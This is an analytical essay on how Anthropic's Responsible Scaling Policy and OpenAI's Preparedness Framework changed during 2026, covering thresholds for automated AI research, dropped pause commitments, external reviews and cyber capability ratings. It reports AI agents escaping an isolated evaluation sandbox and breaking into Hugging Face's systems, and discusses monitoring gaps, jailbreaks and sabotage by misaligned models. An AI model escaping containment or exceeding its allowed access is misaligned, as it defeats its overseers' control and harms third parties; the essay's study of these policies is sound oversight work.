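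How much a looser threshold matters depends on what Anthropic must do once it is reached. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy is a plan of action with no real commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. He is right that a threshold with few binding consequences is less valuable. But reaching this one still leads to specific plans, including "moonshot" research on security, logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and external review of the results.

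### Deciding whether Anthropic has reached it

The version 2 policies required Anthropic to write an affirmative case if a model could automate entry-level research. The case had to describe the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and what the company had done about them. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

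At the launch of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 alongside the determination. This was a good response now that tests could no longer show reliably whether a model had crossed the threshold. Much of the threshold's value lay in the analysis that crossing it would have required, and Anthropic now did similar work whether or not it judged that a model had crossed. The arrangement resembles a precautionary classification, except that Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold.

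The table of thresholds in version 3.1 omits the entry-level threshold. Anthropic doesn't mention removing it in its notes on that version, so it presumably did so in the rewrite, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination. Since April the policy has included a remark that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Automation of entry-level research would be an obvious candidate for such a threshold.

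After the rewrite, Anthropic made its case in periodic Risk Reports covering all its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that in its own research, people's answers to such surveys were poorly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration short of full automation. An outside reader could not have settled the dispute because, as METR noted in an updated review, the case relied heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

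The August 2026 report was the first under the July wording. Version 3.4 also let Anthropic set a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and the report covered models as of 15 July, one week after the amendment took effect. In the public text, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private text, where, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

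METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the footnote's terms, that is a scale-up of about 76× a year, compared with a threshold of 81×. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

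The July amendment may have made a difference here. Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI. If that faster pace lasted three model generations, it counts toward *f*, the record that progress must now double. Under the April wording, the 2025 pace would have mattered only as evidence about *c*.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5× in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September 2026. Later that autumn, the system card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7×, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9×. The September figure was a lower bound, and benchmark scores trail behind the leading indicators that Anthropic used in August, so the figure doesn't show that progress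 had slowed since July.

According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On the footnote's baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to 27× to about 470× a year, and the 81× threshold is well inside that range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said she was giving her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

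Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are credible, but the second gets stronger as the acceleration grows, so the public will tend to see less of the evidence as the threshold becomes more important.

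Anthropic announced the decision in an amended prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner reports that the company stated there that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Eight days earlier, it had written only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a system card dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

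The two findings are compatible because the threshold no longer describes only what a single model can do. Since the rewrite, Anthropic can also reach it through its pace across several models, and this need not coincide with the release of any one of them. The policy also allows the company to act on what it will "observe or expect". This is valuable because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time the acceleration appears in benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. However, a determination based on expectations is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, and METR could not publish those. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

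The threshold was therefore still reached under July's looser wording, which delayed the finding by about four months at most.

Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 12 November, when Zinner found no later version on Anthropic's policy page. Earlier that month, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reported that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he wanted to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development.

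### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Amending a safeguard can loosen a policy as much as amending a threshold. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic changed a footnote on which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices make CBRN weapons.

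The reasons Anthropic gives in the changelog depend on what each threshold is meant to prevent. For CBRN weapons, the main fear was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats a model's restrictions on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. For automated research, the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

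This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but it has little bearing on severity. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds one, but it cannot recall stolen weights. A single thief who published them would give everyone a model without safeguards.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic had revised its thresholds only six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, without changing this footnote. When a company relaxes a requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has corrected a mistake, lowered the standard to what it could achieve, or both. Calling the change a "minor revision" added to the doubt, since it removed a whole class of attackers from the standard.

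Anthropic still addresses insider threats at the automated research threshold, where it recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. It does not commit to doing so alone, though its own plans include monitoring for insiders. Treating the two levels differently is defensible if the weaker models don't justify the cost of this protection.

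### Redefining novel weapons

The May 2026 amendment (version 3.3) is harder to classify because it partly raised and partly lowered the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.1, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

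Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the rare expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Using the model, this team could take a weapon all the way from design to release. If only the best AI models of 2023 were available, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do so.

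Anthropic's stated reason was that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The revision makes the threshold easier to apply, because an assessor can ask whether a specialist is still necessary, which is a more definite question than whether help is "significant". The fixed 2023 baseline also guards against risk creep. The threshold is now stricter on severity, since it covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19.

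The June version is looser on ability. A model might help such a team at every stage and halve the time the work takes, but leave one problem that only a specialist can solve. If the weapon could do far more harm than COVID-19, that model would have met the threshold in April but not in June. The amendment changed only which models would trigger Anthropic's planned response. In both versions, that response was protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most likely threats.

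## Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026

Through two years of amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept the premise that it would hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, and stop if it couldn't. It gave up that premise on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its safeguards fall behind its models.

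### Why Anthropic stopped amending

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, names "forcing functions" as one of the policies' original goals. A company that has declared a model unsafe without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build them in time. Anthropic thinks this part worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it built filters that block questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it considers reasonable.

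Other parts of the earlier policy disappointed Anthropic. It had expected crossing a threshold to be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and rivals to act. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic responded with precautionary classifications, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to make sacrifices.

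Specifying controls in advance was also difficult. Anthropic had described its first two safety levels in detail but left the higher ones largely unspecified. Anthropic calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and leaves the choice of controls open.

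The third reason matters most. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, so one company that stops may achieve little or even make things worse. Some invented figures show how this could happen. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

If one of them stops, the total falls to 7.8%. But if the other four then rush to win its customers, and their risk rises to 2.5% each, the total returns to 9.6%. If the pause instead alarmed governments enough to push the other four down to 1.5% each, the total would fall to 5.9%. The argument therefore depends on how the others react. Anthropic expected the first reaction, because federal policy in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that it could meet the highest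 security levels alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Another reported justification for the rewrite is that the old structure may have discouraged candour. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reaching a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

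Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is, by itself, a poor reason to drop a promise to stop. It supports more caution, which Anthropic's precautionary classifications already provided. The decision therefore has to rest on the claim about other developers.

### Plans, recommendations and reports

The core of version 3.0 is a table that lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry at each threshold. The two are nearly the same for weapons that a novice could make with a model's help, because Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to satisfy the recommendation. They differ most at the threshold for automated research (the previous section covers its changing wording). Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic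 itself plans research projects, better monitoring and published reports.

A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, turns those plans into public goals, many with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, but it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it.

The third element is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must describe the dangers from its public models, and from any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and explain why the benefits justify them. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from models competitors have already released. This helps guard against risk creep, because the reports can show a large total risk even when each model adds only a little.

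The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors would create anyway, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic made outside review of a report compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the automated research threshold, and is redacted so heavily that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. In version 3.2, two months later, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

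An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
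| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose the company that makes Alder, the invented model from earlier sections, has adopted these commitments and finds that Alder is highly capable. A careless rival is three months behind. The first commitment doesn't apply because the rival will soon catch up, and the second doesn't because it applies only if every competitor has strong safeguards. The company only has to try to copy any better safeguards it finds. So neither promise requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably when delay is most valuable.

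The new policy also shifts the burden of proof. A precautionary classification requires safeguards when there is uncertainty about a model, whereas this policy releases Anthropic from its promise if it is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 contains no such sentence. It includes recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only remaining parts of the promise are in the first two rows of the table.

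The old promise was weaker than it sounded because, as Williams and Freund describe, earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

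Anthropic could have proceeded under either policy if a rival were careless, but the rewrite reversed the default. Before February, the company started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a sentence clarifying that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic said this had also been true under version 3.0. The sentence corrects a possible misreading, but it doesn't restore any part of the promise, because a company can pause whether or not its policy says so.

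### Honesty about limits, or a broken promise

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third, because a promise that a company won't keep misleads the people who rely on it. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about the future.

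Critics reply that people had already relied on the promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on the old text. But he argues that it broke promises that had influenced important decisions, and that this makes later agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding and had not corrected them. The argument from honesty is a good defence of the February 2026 text, but it also counts against Anthropic for having let that belief stand since 2023.

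Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on an independent blog, goes further, describing the old commitment as a brake and its replacement as paperwork. The essay accepts the reasoning that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave to Time. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, Kaplan saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The essayist is worried because this reasoning is sound. Nobody had to act in bad faith for the industry's strongest safety promise to disappear once it became a disadvantage, so other voluntary promises will probably disappear too.

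This is a better criticism than the charge of hypocrisy. Williams and Freund mainly reply that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, which partly concedes the point. They acknowledge that the promise was still useful, because releasing a model in breach of it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release won't have the same effect. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports a related worry among observers, that risk could now rise gradually without any single point that triggers an alarm.

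As a fourth option, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have added unconditional promises that would be easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Competition hardly explains why a company wouldn't promise a board vote, though it can explain why one won't promise to stop. They add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective problem, it should also campaign harder for regulation.

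Commerce and politics may have contributed to the rewrite. Tech Trenches notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise, though the essayist doesn't claim that one caused the other. NDTV reports that the rewrite appeared in a week when the US defence secretary had given the company until Friday to open its technology to unrestricted military use. That dispute was about who may use the models and for what, which Anthropic's separate usage policy covers, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

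### What only a rewrite could do, and what it cost

Anthropic could have added Risk Reports and the Roadmap to version 2.2. It had published an early form of Risk Report in May 2025, and it promised sabotage reports for new models without rewriting the policy. But amendments could not easily remove the premise that one company could keep its own risk acceptable, because every threshold and safeguard depended on that premise.

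Anthropic could have weakened that premise one clause at a time. It writes that it considered defining the higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Each definition would have looked like a technical detail, and outsiders might have noticed the overall retreat only years later. The rewrite presented the whole change on one day, so outsiders could argue about it. But it also combined new transparency with a weaker promise, so people who might have welcomed the transparency and rejected the weaker promise had to judge the two together.

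The main drawback was that Anthropic became less predictable. Under version 2.2, a regulator, an employee or a rival could expect Anthropic either to have the required safeguards or to stop, unless it openly used the escape clause. Now they can expect a report within six months, but they can't tell from the policy what Anthropic will decide. This also hurts the company's own aims, because a rival that is willing to slow down if Anthropic does needs to know when Anthropic would. Less predictability was lost at the highest levels, because Anthropic had never defined the safeguards for them.

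The procedure for changing the policy adds little certainty. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent it doesn't need. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice or a chance to comment. The same officer who proposes changes also interprets the policy and approves decisions about models. However, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

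### The new instruments in use

Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, on schedule. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous one and divides Anthropic's case about misaligned models, those pursuing goals their developers never intended, into eight numbered claims with stated degrees of confidence. For instance, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. This format helps critics say which claim they think fails. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but that review deserves little weight on whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

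METR's outside reviews have been more valuable, because they showed that the public wording in August was more reassuring than the private text. But the METR review that Zinner links to is dated 5 November, almost three months after the report. By then, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

Anthropic concluded in November that it had reached the threshold, but Zinner found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The public first learned of this determination, the most important under the new policy, from the amended prospectus for investors, in which Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under version 2.2, reaching a closely related threshold would have required Anthropic to have the next level of safeguards or to stop, unless it used the escape clause. Under version 3, the finding leads to the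 research, monitoring and reporting in Anthropic's own column of the table.

By its own assessment, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by 2 April. One was to launch ambitious security research projects. Meeting it shows only that the projects had begun, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals. The other was to produce an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

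A third, harder goal was for Anthropic to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and expressed only moderate confidence in meeting it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This grade is more informative than the first two because outsiders' results provided the benchmark, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

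EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company added a goal of publishing a framework on how fast AI development should proceed, since the policy's rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down, though no promise required it to. Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of the next training run from November to January. Eadicicco reports that the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models' weights. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may work on future models. Amodei described the delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger.

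The decision weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down while competitors continued, but it doesn't show that the old promise was unnecessary. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the decision followed mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, so outside pressure may have partly taken the promise's place. Amodei still rejects a general halt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling one "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

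Amodei may extend the six-week delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A pause under version 2.2 would have ended once Anthropic had the safeguards the policy required, but this delay has no published test for when it should end. The framework on pace, due on 15 January, would be an obvious place to publish one.

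## OpenAI's cyber threshold, from High to Critical

While Anthropic rewrote and amended its policy in 2026, OpenAI left the text of its framework unchanged and made a series of decisions about particular models. In February it began treating one model as possibly dangerous in cybersecurity. By November it had rated two models at the framework's highest level, for which the framework prescribed a halt but no safeguards.

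### What the framework required

OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. According to AGORA's database entry, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it limited the deployment or development of models based on their level of risk. OpenAI published version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. Under this version, the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

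The cyber thresholds concern "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and attacks on "hardened" (well-defended) systems.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High-standard security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
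| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

A High model makes familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, while a Critical one could make attacks for which nobody has prepared.

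OpenAI dropped the beta's "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules on usage and model behaviour, because it decided that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No level of persuasive ability now triggers a safeguard under it.

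A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly admit the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition sets a minimum, but a low one if the rival is reckless. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

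Version 2 of the framework was much less complete for Critical than for High. Its appendix of example safeguards, such as filters, identity checks and monitors, covered only High. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The condition for ending the halt was weak. OpenAI did not say what a Critical standard would contain or promise to publish one before resuming work. Management appoints OpenAI leaders to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, and management decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So the company could end a halt by specifying safeguards that it judged to be good enough.

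### Treating a model as High

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was below the High cyber threshold, but expected its models to cross it soon. Scores on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

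GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill and set a pass mark. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

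A model that failed one test was probably below the High threshold, but passing all three didn't establish that a model had reached it. The tests were easier than real attacks, since even the most realistic one had no active defenders and less clutter than a working network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High but couldn't rule this out, so it classified the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he announced it as the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

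Such a judgement can be close. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. That model scored 87% on the benchmark for consistency and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a gap of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The two models did equally well on capture the flag. A precautionary rule is sensible here because a test this coarse cannot locate a threshold exactly.

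The classification brought safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

It also started a dispute about safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a breach could have led to fines. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a harmful goal over a long period without human direction. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that it had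 clarified its intent in the system card.

The critics have the better reading. In version 2, the phrase about autonomy appears in the description of one risk, that a model might bypass OpenAI's own controls. The list of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's position has some basis, because the framework allows it to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model can't act autonomously. But OpenAI had to show this, and it conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

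OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently on the two questions. It added safeguards when it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but accepted proxy tests and expert judgement as enough to leave safeguards out when it couldn't measure autonomy definitively. The system card then served as an amendment, since it settled the meaning of a disputed clause for later models. But it had no version number or changelog entry, and OpenAI published it on the day of the release.

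### A breach during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had not classed either model as Critical. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and did not announce a level for the unreleased model at the time. But in September it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, and it has said that Astra was not involved in the breach.

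Several outside experts thought the models already met the Critical threshold. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says that a plain reading of the framework would make them Critical, though he sees room for dispute because the exploits may not have covered "all severity levels". That doubt applies only to the first half of the definition. A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, and whether these models did so depends on what counts as "novel" and "hardened". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and promised a technical report.

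Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools. This monitoring seems to have missed at least part of the evaluation that went wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, according to retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

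If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was using them in the wrong places. Under version 2, a High rating led to safeguards for outside release and large-scale internal use. An evaluation is not obviously either, although it can be the most dangerous setting. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools.

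The framework therefore covered the danger itself better than the place where it arose. OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes, the sealed environments in which OpenAI runs models, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the framework required safeguards throughout development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI learns whether a model is Critical by testing it, so safeguards that start only after a Critical rating come too late to protect the first tests.

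An earlier Critical rating for the unreleased model might still have prevented the breach, because that rating would have triggered a halt. It is safer to give every powerful model a basic level of isolation and monitoring before anyone knows its rating. OpenAI has since moved in this direction.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like the February classification, this one was precautionary, but it affected OpenAI's own work far more. The company paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

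Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI did not stop all work on the model, although the framework called for a halt if a model was Critical. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that its new controls already met a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't specify whether OpenAI must treat a model that might be Critical as if it were.

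On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. That score alone was weak evidence, because the model could have seen material about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this set, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

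Expert-led tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. In a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results show that Astra could defeat some very well-defended software. They don't prove that it could do so at "all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not specify which half of the definition Astra had met. OpenAI was still right to call the model Critical. Browsers and operating systems are among the hardest targets, so a model that can break into them can probably break into many others, and waiting for proof that Astra could break into a long list of systems would have defeated the purpose of the threshold.

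Later evidence made the extrapolation look reasonable. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical as well. The news outlet CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. At first, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

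### Isolation, monitoring and the paused workloads

The framework did not list safeguards for the Critical level, so after rating Astra, OpenAI still had to work out how to isolate the model, which activities to monitor and which work could continue.

OpenAI had started on some of this before the Astra finding. Right after the July breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each training run, evaluation or other computing job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

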